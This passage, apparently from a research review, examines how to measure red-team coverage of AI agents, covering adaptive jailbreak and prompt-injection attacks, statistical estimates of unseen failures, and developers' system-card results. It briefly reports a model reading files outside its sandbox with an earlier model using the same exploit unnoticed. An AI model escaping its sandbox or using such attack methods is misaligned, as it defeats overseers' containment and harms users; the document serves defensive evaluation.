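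Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later found the same problem in defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and another defence that repeats the user's request. An automated search that learned from its failed attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure the judge had not wrongly counted them as successes.

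These attackers had large computing budgets, and Nasr and colleagues chose a promising method for each defence. The rates therefore show whether a determined attacker could break a defence, not how often an ordinary one would. The warning still holds for a team deciding whether to tick off an item, because a fixed set of old attacks can fail almost completely against a weak defence. Similarly, ASPIRE succeeded where an earlier tool had found almost nothing, although the two worked under different constraints.

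More recent models are harder to attack, but some attacks still succeed. In the competition analysed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, there were more than 400 participants, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. A team that made only a few dozen attempts on the most robust model could easily have found no successful attack. More capable models were not consistently more robust, which is a further reason not to rely on general test scores alone.

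The competition's results also suggest testing a new system with attacks that have beaten more robust models. Those attacks often worked on less robust models, but the reverse was not true. If an attack has beaten only a weak model, its failure against the office assistant is therefore poor evidence that the assistant is safe.

### What to record for each item

To make a coverage claim checkable, a team can record the judge, the number of tries, the attacker and the budget for each item. The invented record below covers the path from an email to the office assistant's invoice tool.

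| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | a program that reads the payment log; it recognised 48 of 50 false payments staged as a check |
| Tries | 300, from 30 attack texts run ten times each, with the assistant's memory reset before every run |
| Outcomes | no payments; 12 payment requests stopped by the confirmation step; 41 unfinished attempts; 247 refused or ignored |
| Attacker | a named model and version that rewrites failed attacks and has beaten a similar assistant |
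| Budget | 20 hours of computing and five hours of expert time, with access to replies and logs but not to the model's weights |

With this judge, the average rate of false payments for these texts is below about 1% by the rule of three. However, the attacker got the model to request a payment in 12 runs (4%), and only the confirmation step stopped the money from moving. The item can count as covered for the complete product at the 1% level, but the team has found a weakness in the model itself. If a later version drops the confirmation step, the old result no longer applies.

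The record should also include the date of the test. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears, because attackers can use that model too. A team can then rerun the same item with the new model as the attacker to see whether the 300 failures were due to the assistant's defences or to the old attacker's limits.

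## Estimating what the campaign has not found

Coverage and mutation scores depend on a list of tools, techniques or planted faults, but other stopping rules need only the pattern of a campaign's findings to estimate what it has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed such rules from ecology, where researchers use a sample of insects to estimate how many species they have not caught. Each test corresponds to a captured insect, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the insect's species. If many kinds of failure have appeared only once in a campaign, it has probably missed others that are about as rare.

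### The chance that the next attack finds something new

Suppose the office assistant's red team runs 500 attacks and finds 20 kinds of failure. Eight kinds appeared once, four appeared twice and the other eight appeared more often. If an attack chosen at random from the 500 had come last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure only if none of the other 499 had produced the same kind. This is true of eight attacks, so the chance that the next attack finds a new kind of failure is about 8/500, or 1.6%.

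This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. With f₁ for the number of kinds seen exactly once in n attacks,

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

A short calculation shows why the estimate works. If each attack triggers a certain kind of failure with probability p, that kind appears exactly once in n attacks with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected chance that an attack finds something new after n − 1 others. On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for the 500th attack and slightly too high for the 501st. This holds regardless of how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

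The estimate is an upper limit only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend it as a safe limit for release decisions because it errs on the high side. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. With 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance of encountering an undiscovered defect averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the samples. With 100 reports, it was at least as high in 89%.

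The formula is also uninformative when a campaign finds no failures, because f₁ is then zero and so is the estimate. Böhme avoids this by counting all behaviours rather than only failures. A failure that has never occurred would be a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of a new failure. For an agent, each distinct sequence of tool calls could count as a behaviour. If 30 sequences appeared only once in 500 failed attacks, the upper bound would be 6%, ten times the 0.6% that the rule of three gives.

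### How many kinds remain

The Chao1 estimator, which AgentAssay uses to guess the number of possible paths, also estimates the total number of kinds. With f₂ for the number of kinds seen exactly twice,

total ≈ kinds found + f₁²/(2f₂).

For the campaign, this gives 20 + 64/8 = 28, so about eight kinds remain unseen. If all the rare kinds are equally likely and each appears λ times per campaign on average, the numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice should be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The team saw eight kinds once and four kinds twice, which makes λ equal to 1, so the number of unseen kinds should also be eight. If some rare kinds are much rarer than others, more than eight are missing, so Chao1 is best read as a minimum.

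A team can use the same counts to judge whether more testing is worthwhile. By Böhme's extrapolation formulas, another 500 attacks should reveal about five of the eight missing kinds and lower the chance that the next attack reveals a new kind to about 0.6%. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would take about 1,390 more attacks. The team can set a stopping rule by agreeing in advance on the chance at which it will stop.

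All of these figures depend on a few small counts. If two of the four kinds seen twice had turned up a third time, the estimated total would be 36 instead of 28. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answered the same question 15 times. It gave six different answers, three of them only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 20%. One more answer seen only once would have raised the estimate to 27%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%. The paper's correction moves an estimate towards 50% when the estimate depends heavily on kinds seen once. In 360 experiments on simulated data and text collections, the correction made estimates from small samples more stable.

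### Attackers who learn from earlier attacks

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every attack is an independent draw from the same source, but red teams try variations on attacks that succeed. This turns kinds seen once into kinds seen several times and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, a team that reruns every success to confirm it, and counts the reruns, has no kinds seen only once, so its estimate is zero. A search that avoids what it has already found, as PI-Hunter does, raises the estimate.

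Some evidence suggests that the method tolerates adaptation. Böhme tested it on six open-source programs using AFL, a fuzzer that also learns from earlier inputs, in campaigns that ran for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the campaigns went on. But fuzzing campaigns contain far more than 500 tests, so errors that shrink over a long fuzzing campaign may still be large when a red team stops.

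In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A team can account for this by counting sessions instead of attacks. Suppose the 500 attacks came from 20 separate sessions. The eight kinds seen once each belong to a single session, so the sessions averaged at least 8/20 = 0.4 kinds that no other session found. The next session should then find at least 0.4 new kinds on average. The sessions must be independent, which for Kaur means that each starts fresh with a different operator or random seed and shares no information with the others.

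Leaving out whole runs and recomputing an estimated total can show how uncertain it is. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho et al., 2026) used Chao1 to estimate how many short pieces of text could improve a prompt for a given task. For one task, the estimate from three sampling runs was 337, but it ranged from 159 to 498 when one run at a time was left out.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose checking an estimator by grouping tests into larger or smaller blocks. A reliable estimate of the total should stay about the same. They planned to try this on 32 real programs with 12 estimators, and a red team could run the same check by grouping its sessions.

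### When the attacks or the system change

The estimate describes the next attack from the same source, so it doesn't cover techniques invented after the campaign. It also depends on the attacker. In the same task, Spangher and colleagues' estimate rose from 337 to 1,061 when a frontier model replaced the small model Qwen3-8B as the source of the texts. If attacks behave similarly, the 28 kinds of failure are what this red team could eventually find, not everything wrong with the assistant.

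Repairs change the system and can expose failures that earlier ones had hidden. Suppose the assistant crashes during 10% of the attacks. Nobody knows what those attacks would have done without the crash, so once developers fix it, up to 10% of attacks could lead to a new failure. The old estimate of 1.6% does not account for these failures, because it was based on the kinds of failure seen only once, and the crash was common. The team has to start counting again after the repair.

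### What counts as one kind of failure

The two formulas also need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind. Spangher and colleagues show how much this rule affects the estimates. For each of five tasks, they collected 180 pieces of text and grouped them by shared words. Under a strict rule, two pieces counted as the same kind only if they shared at least half of their combined words. Nearly every piece was then its own kind, and the estimated chance that the next piece would be a new kind stayed near 100% however long the sampling went on. When they applied a looser rule to the same texts, requiring only a quarter of the words to match, that chance fell and the estimated total number of kinds became finite, ranging from about 191 for one task to about 550 for another.

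These were pieces of prompts, not attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to a red team. Suppose 60 of the 500 attacks on the office assistant succeeded, all worded differently, and each of the four action tools was involved in several of them.

| What counts as a kind | Kinds found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each exact wording | 60 | 60 | 0 | 12% | 1,830 |
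| The team's own categories | 20 | 8 | 4 | 1.6% | 28 |
| The action tool involved | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

(When no kind appears twice, Chao1 replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.)

The team therefore has to define its categories in advance, as it does with the level of detail in a list of techniques. One sensible rule is to treat two failures as the same kind if a single repair would stop both. This ties the count to the work the developer has to do, although people may still disagree about what a single repair is.

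Failures the judge can't recognise never enter the data, and its occasional false alarms can inflate the estimate by adding kinds of failure that appear only once.

### A bound for one attacker

If the attacks are roughly independent and the categories are fixed, the team can still make a limited claim. According to Böhme, the estimate applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient tool. For the office assistant, the team could fairly write that if it continued in the same way, about one attack in 60 would reveal a new kind of failure that its judge can detect.

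The claim does not extend to a different attacker. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the remaining failures lie among inputs that the red team almost never sends and another attacker sends nearly every time. The red team's estimate would then be close to zero, while the other attacker would almost always succeed. To rule this out, a team needs separate evidence that the two attackers choose similar inputs.

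The 1.6% is also not the share of users who will meet a new failure, because a red team deliberately chooses unusual inputs and its attacks are not a sample of ordinary use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas interpret the estimate as a share of users only when the reports come from ordinary users of a test version.

A campaign by an adaptive attacker that finds no failures can still count as evidence if the team knows how often such campaigns find failures in unsafe and acceptable models. In Kaur's example, a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine (0.9/0.1). If the campaign instead finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5, and even five clean results together are weaker evidence than one from the first kind of campaign. The team has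 to estimate the 90% figure by testing models known to have the flaw, such as those with planted flaws.

### Situations with too few tests

A situation can also be poorly tested without being entirely new. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure the share of real use that falls in situations with fewer than τ examples in the data:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), added over every situation x with fewer than τ examples,

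where P(x) is how often situation x occurs in real use. With τ = 1, this is the chance of a situation with no examples, which the Good–Turing estimate approximates.

For the office assistant, τ could be 60, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once if it works 5% of the time. If 30% of real attacks used paths that the team had tested fewer than 60 times, the blind-spot mass would be 30%. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time on the well-tested paths, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%. To calculate this range, the team has to know how often attackers use each path, and attackers can change that at any time.

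Pal and colleagues applied the measure to wearable motion sensors and to 275 hospital admissions, not to AI attacks. In both cases, about 95% of the probability fell in situations with fewer than five examples. This result depended on distinguishing finely between situations. In one public dataset, classifying the same data by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity type raised the number of observed situations from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass also rose.

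They also treated each situation's share of the sample as its true probability. Every unseen situation then has a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 the calculated blind-spot mass would always be zero. Their 95% therefore shows how thinly the data cover situations that did occur, not how much is missing altogether.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Other methods estimate how often a failure the team can already describe will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, uses small tests to predict failures in much larger deployments. It predicts the effect of more requests, whereas SABER predicts the effect of more tries at each request.

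For each prompt in a test set, Jones and colleagues measured p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and used only the ten highest values. As the number of prompts grows, the highest p tends to rise, with −ln p shrinking by about the same factor for each tenfold increase. Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works 0.03% of the time (−ln p = 8) and the most effective of 1,000 works 1.8% of the time (−ln p = 4). Since −ln p halved, the forecast for 10,000 prompts is −ln p = 2, or 13.5%. A red team can therefore forecast a serious weakness before it finds a prompt that works reliably.

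Tests of this forecasting method used requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. Sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast how likely the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. Most of the experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quicker to compute than the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most effective prompt would work on more than half of attempts.

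A factor of ten is a wide margin, but using such a forecast is much better than treating a clean test as proof of safety. The bigger limitation is that the prompts in the small and large sets came from the same source and did not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues did not test how well the forecasts hold when the source changes.

A developer with access to the model's internals can use importance sampling instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, sampling its replies, and weighting each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 10% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.01%. The method can estimate rates of this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually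 contain no harmful replies.

The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling on much rarer events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling beat both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolated from the model's internal values. However, the models had at most four layers, and the rare event was the output of a single word or part of a word. The method also needs an exact description of how often each input occurs, which nobody has for attackers.

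### Comparing two red teams

Two red teams can estimate the total by comparing their findings, a method called capture–recapture. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Eick and colleagues applied the idea to software inspections. If one team finds n₁ kinds of failure, another finds n₂, and m kinds appear on both lists,

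total ≈ n₁n₂/m.

Suppose the first team finds 20 kinds of failure and the second finds 15, ten of which the first team also found. The first team found two thirds of the second team's list, so it probably found about two thirds of all the kinds that exist, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25 kinds, so about five remain.

A corrected version by Chapman reduces bias in small samples and still works when the lists have nothing in common:

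total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

The correction gives 29.5 for this example. The standard variance formula, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out for a comparison of two classifiers, gives a 95% interval of about 23 to 36. The teams have already found 25 kinds, so the data are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 11 missing kinds. The correction can also mislead. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case in which one reviewer found nothing and another found 12 defects, and gets a total of exactly 12, which is not evidence that nothing is left.

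The method assumes that a failure found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. If both teams favour the same attacks, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 40 kinds of failure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team finds 18 kinds, 13 of which the other team also finds, so together they find 23. The formula estimates a total of about 25, which suggests that the teams have missed two kinds when they have actually missed 17.

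Real teams favour the same attacks. *STAR* (2024) reports that testers given open-ended instructions in exercises by Anthropic and at the DEF CON hacker conference concentrated on malicious use and on narrow failures such as the release of personal data. Automated testers may overlap even more. *PROBE* (2026) compared software bugs found by coding agents with a set found by people. Nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with one another far more than with the human set, even within a single type of bug. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs missed and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine found. Using models from two different developers therefore doesn't make two red teams independent.

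Pairing people with an automated attacker should reduce this bias, but too little overlap in scope causes the opposite error. If one team tests only audio and the other only text, they will share few findings because they divided the work, and the formula will overestimate the total. Both teams need the same scope, and neither should see the other's results before the comparison.

### No test yet on a real red-team campaign

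Nobody appears to have checked any of these estimates of unseen kinds against a real red-team campaign. Böhme's evidence comes from fuzzing, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas used only simulated defects. The closest work on language models, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), uses a version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how many theorems a model can produce but has not yet produced. Liyanage and colleagues say that even for ordinary software, researchers lack large programs with a known true total.

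A red team can test its estimate of how many kinds of failure it has missed, without knowing the true total, by holding out part of its own data. The 38,961 attacks described in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) would be enough for a trial. The testers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful on average, so the data contain thousands of failures to sort into kinds. Researchers could define the categories first, use some of the attacks to estimate how many new kinds of failure the rest contain, and then count them. They should split the data by tester, because a random split of attacks would put each tester's habits in both parts. The estimate could then look accurate but fail for the next person who attacks the system.

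## What standards and developers' reports say about coverage

To apply any of these criteria, an outside reader needs to know what a red team attacked, how often, and with what attacker. That information usually has to come from the team's own report, so the reader depends on disclosure guidance and on what developers publish.

### What OWASP asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, directly asks for adequacy criteria in its guide *AI security testing*. It says a team should set minimum coverage criteria before testing an agent: which layers of the system it will test, how deeply, and with how large a set of attacks. The guide says that "coverage gaps are findings", so the team should then list the kinds of threat it didn't test.

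OWASP divides an agent into four layers. The examples apply them to the office assistant.

| Layer | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | an email with a planted instruction to pay an invoice |
| Tool execution | a payment request with the wrong account number, sent directly to the software that checks tool calls |
| Infrastructure | an attack that tries to get the assistant to alter its own logs |
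| Communication between agents | a forged message from a second agent that researches suppliers |

The fourth layer exists only if the assistant can delegate work. The team should leave it out of the total for an assistant that works alone, but a report on an assistant that can delegate is incomplete without it.

For systems that look up documents before answering, OWASP similarly asks teams to state which document sources, search settings and access boundaries they tested. Teams should also plant attacks in documents that the search ranks low, since testing with a document that always comes first shows little about ordinary searches. Because results vary between runs, teams should report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail.

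The guidance leaves three choices to the team. It doesn't specify how many attacks are enough for a layer, so a team can set its minimum at one. The four layers also don't separate text from images or sound, so typed attacks alone could cover all of them. Finally, OWASP tells teams testing for prompt injection to set aside any attack whose success they would accept. This is sensible, but a team that sets aside 20 of 100 attacks and runs the rest can report 100% coverage, so readers also need to see the 20 excluded attacks.

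Red teams had few agreed practices to draw on when they began testing language models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. Participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged that red teaming had no best practices. CSET recommended that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect and publish best practices. Regulation affects who does the testing. Anthropic hires external evaluators under the framework it uses to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

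### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared within days of each other in September 2026. Several of Anthropic's tests come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions.

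| Test | What the attacks targeted | Tries | Whether the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | coding, tool use and screens, in 37 scenarios | results for 1, 10 and 15 | no, it used 1,804 attacks from past competitions |
| Anthropic, coding | 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | it trained against earlier Claude models in the same scenarios |
| Anthropic, computer use | screens, in 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | it trained on the same scenarios |
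| Anthropic, browser | screenshots and page text, in 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | no, the attacks came from tests on Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI, static jailbreaks | prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity | a fixed set | no, attacking models wrote them for earlier GPT models |
| OpenAI, conversations | several turns | results for each number of tries | yes |
| OpenAI, prompt injection | content from third parties | average per query | an automated attacker, GPT-Red |

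OpenAI also tests forbidden requests that combine text with images. These tests cover the image modality, but to tell whether they are strictly cross-modal, a reader would need to know whether the text and the image are each harmless alone.

Anthropic usefully breaks down its results by setting. After 15 tries, attacks from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time overall, 4.1% when the agent worked through a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0% in other tool use. The breakdown is still coarser than a list of paths. The browser test combines screenshots and page text in one rate, and pasted text isn't a separate setting, although training on tool results once made an early model more vulnerable to attacks in pasted text.

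All four of Anthropic's tests stop after a fixed number of tries, and the budget of 10 per browser scenario is small. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of the 110 scenarios. But on the assumptions behind the rule of three, 10 failed tries only show that the attack success rate in a scenario is below 26%, while 200 would show that it is below 1.5%. The result is therefore better evidence about the average scenario than about any particular one.

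OpenAI uses two different measures. In the conversation test, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n tries. For prompt injection, OpenAI reports the average pass rate per query, which rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent tries at a 0.21% failure rate would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

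The companies test under different conditions, so these figures don't show whose model is safer. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests include the classifiers that can pass a request to an older model, while OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon as using another budget, 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker.

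The meaning of "coverage" also varies. OpenAI describes improving "coverage over universal jailbreaks" in its preparations for Astra, meaning how many known attacks its defences handle. Defences can handle every known jailbreak even if the red team tried only a small part of the technique list.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Anthropic published results that show how little a list of covered scenarios establishes on its own. Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade, its automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 tries per scenario for each version. The second version had trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The table shows the share of tries that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. The models used extended reasoning, and the filter for injected instructions was off.

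| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) |

Both campaigns had 100% scenario coverage, but the success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold from the first to the second, and Opus 5 went from looking much safer than Fable 5.1 to looking much less safe. The two campaigns would look identical in a report that gave only the number of scenarios and tries.

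Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was scored on, and real attackers don't usually know their target so well. That is a fair reason not to treat 56.87% as a forecast, but it doesn't explain the change in ranking, since both attackers had that advantage.

The result also bears on when to retire a test. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection evaluations, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models saturate them, meaning nearly every model now scores close to perfect. A saturated test no longer distinguishes between good models, but the entry points it covers may still be weak. Sonnet 5 withstood 99.7% of the earlier Shade attacks, which looks close to saturation, but a stronger attacker then succeeded in 36 of the same 40 scenarios.

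### Which model answered

The coding test of Fable 5.1 largely tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first Shade test and about 64% in the second.

In both tests, attacks succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 handled. Given the overall success rate of 56.87% in the second test, attacks must have succeeded on roughly 89% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled in that test. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered, which numbered 369 in the first test and 2,826 in the second.

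The overall rate is the right one for users of the combined system, because an attacker doesn't care which model sends the file. Turning on the injection filter lowered that rate to 12.80%. The results for Fable 5.1 alone are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, 2,826 failed attacks put the success rate below about 0.1%, but only for requests the classifier let through. The requests it diverted may have included the attacks most likely to beat Fable 5.1, and the test can't show how the model would have handled them.

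The team should therefore name the exact configuration each item covers. If Anthropic later relaxed the classifier to reduce false alarms, Fable 5.1 would receive attacks that rarely reached it in this test, even though the list of scenarios looked the same.

### Not tested and not reported

If a system card doesn't mention an item, the developer may not have tested it, or may have tested it without publishing the result. The September cards have several kinds of gaps.

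| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| The report names an item as untested | Gray Swan did not test the model Qwen 3.8 on screens |
| The report names an area as thinly tested | Anthropic's automated audit had few scenarios with several agents or very long tasks |
| The developer stopped reporting a test | OpenAI retired two saturated prompt-injection evaluations |
| The report gave a result the wrong label | earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had in fact allowed the models to reason |
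| The developer knew of a gap but left it out | Anthropic's list of the audit's blind spots was incomplete |

A changed default setting caused the tests to be mislabelled. Anyone reading the earlier cards would have counted "without thinking" as covered, although nobody had tested it. Gray Swan found the error, and Anthropic disclosed it and published corrected results. Coverage claims therefore need supporting logs, because a team can be mistaken about what it ran.

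The incomplete list became known because Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid", but reported that its list of blind spots omitted some that staff had already identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic had said that the list was not exhaustive. It agreed with the review's broad conclusions and published the review. Readers of system cards rarely get such a check, but this one provides weaker assurance than an independent audit because the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models.

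When a report doesn't mention a type of input, readers can't tell why. Anthropic, for example, doesn't mention audio among its prompt-injection tests. If the model doesn't accept audio, audio attacks on it are impossible and shouldn't be included in the total used to measure coverage. If a product built on the model transcribes speech first, attacks through the transcript are possible, and whoever builds that product has to test them. Marking audio "not applicable", "not tested" or "tested, result withheld" in the report would tell readers which case applies without revealing any attack.

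Summaries can hide the same gaps. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation the company reports. This claim covers only the reported evaluations.

### The case against checklists

Critics of formal criteria can cite CSET's argument that a red team can show that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, so its results describe a system only at one time and under particular conditions. People already tend to treat "we will red-team this model" as a promise of safety, and a figure such as "95% coverage" could make the misunderstanding worse. Six days after publishing its own card, OpenAI added a similar warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

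News coverage of an earlier model shows how a clean result can become a broad claim. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The September card used a different set of 110 scenarios, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of them with the safeguards off and in none with them on. The results are compatible, but a zero applies only to the attacks and configuration tested. The attack success rate for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 tries also changed, from 2.0% in The Decoder to 4.8% in September. The later figure covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it also reflected Anthropic's fallback to older models.

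Developers and red teams can also end up working to satisfy the checklist. Developers train models to pass the tests they report, and red teams write attacks to cover the listed categories. Under those conditions, a stricter criterion no longer guarantees better fault detection. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train Astra to resist injections and to test that resistance internally, so part of the 99.79% may reflect training against that particular attacker. The company took more care with jailbreaks. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half the fixed prompts, and the attackers in the conversation test were also new to the model.

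Covering more scenarios also leaves fewer tries for each one. With 8,000 tries, a team can attack 40 scenarios 200 times each or 800 scenarios ten times each. If every scenario has a weakness that works 1% of the time, the deep plan finds it in about 35 scenarios and the broad plan in about 76. However, the broad plan has less than a 10% chance of exposing the weakness in any particular scenario, compared with 87% for the deep plan. A rule that counts only the number of scenarios would favour the broad plan even for a payment tool, where missing one weakness could be very expensive.

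A team that bases its list of tests on the available software may cover only what that software was built to find. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources found that each tool has a built-in threat model, meaning assumptions about who attacks, how, and what counts as harm. For instance, a tool that uses planted instructions to steal data doesn't fully test whether an assistant might destroy files while helping a well-meaning user. Of the 18 tools that could directly attack a system, more than half relied on AI judges. None explicitly supported human scoring, and their documentation didn't cover how reliable the AI judges were.

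Unscripted experts are valuable because they can test for problems that aren't on the list. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner found Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner then discovered that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit unnoticed. Anthropic's prompt-injection testing has also included a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for attacks that work.

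CSET considers AI systems too uncreative to replace outsiders. Shade's results weaken this as a general claim, although its developers combine automated search with human insight. The stronger argument for outsiders is that they bring different assumptions, which matters whether the regular attacker is a person or a program.

### The case for declaring coverage

None of these objections justifies keeping coverage secret. CSET wants to be able to say that one system "was red-teamed well in comparison to" another. It proposes measurements that would help, such as attacking a model with and without its safeguards, or counting how many characters an attacker must change in a prompt to get past a newer version. Both measurements require a red team to disclose what it tested.

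Disclosure also lets outsiders find weaknesses in the evidence. Readers can see that Opus 4.8 answered most of the coding requests, and that the ranking of models depended on the attacker, only because Anthropic published the details as well as the headline rate of 9.26%.

When a developer names a gap in its coverage, readers can check whether later tests fill it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and scenarios with several agents. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced broader alignment tests that covered longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The acknowledgement may not have caused this change. The announced list doesn't mention scenarios with several agents, so readers know to ask about those next.

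Setting the criteria in advance also helps with awkward results. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model with reduced safety training could run covert influence campaigns. It used two scenarios at three levels of difficulty, with eight runs of each combination, 48 in total. The scores fell in the range associated with the company's higher risk threshold, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the model had scored near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people, who may not react as real people would. Both reasons are good, but the second was true before the first run. If Anthropic had published in advance which conclusions the test could support, readers would know whether it would have raised the same objection to a low score.

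In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about the assessment of biological risk, asking what score would have triggered the next threshold. Mowshowitz calls such assessments "a function of vibes" but thinks they lead to good decisions most of the time, which is some support for expert judgement. However, an outsider can't tell a good judgement from a lucky one without knowing what would have changed it.

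Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. CSET accepts that companies have reasons to withhold details of their tests, and attackers could use a public list of untested areas to choose targets. But a developer can report that it tried 300 attacks through images in emails without publishing the images. If an untested area is too dangerous to reveal publicly, the developer can test it before release or disclose it confidentially to an independent evaluator.

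Reporting coverage doesn't require a minimum score either. A developer can report that its team attacked 14 of the office assistant's 16 paths, name the other two and let readers judge whether that is enough. Without a required score, the team has less reason to run cursory attacks on the last two paths just to count them as covered.
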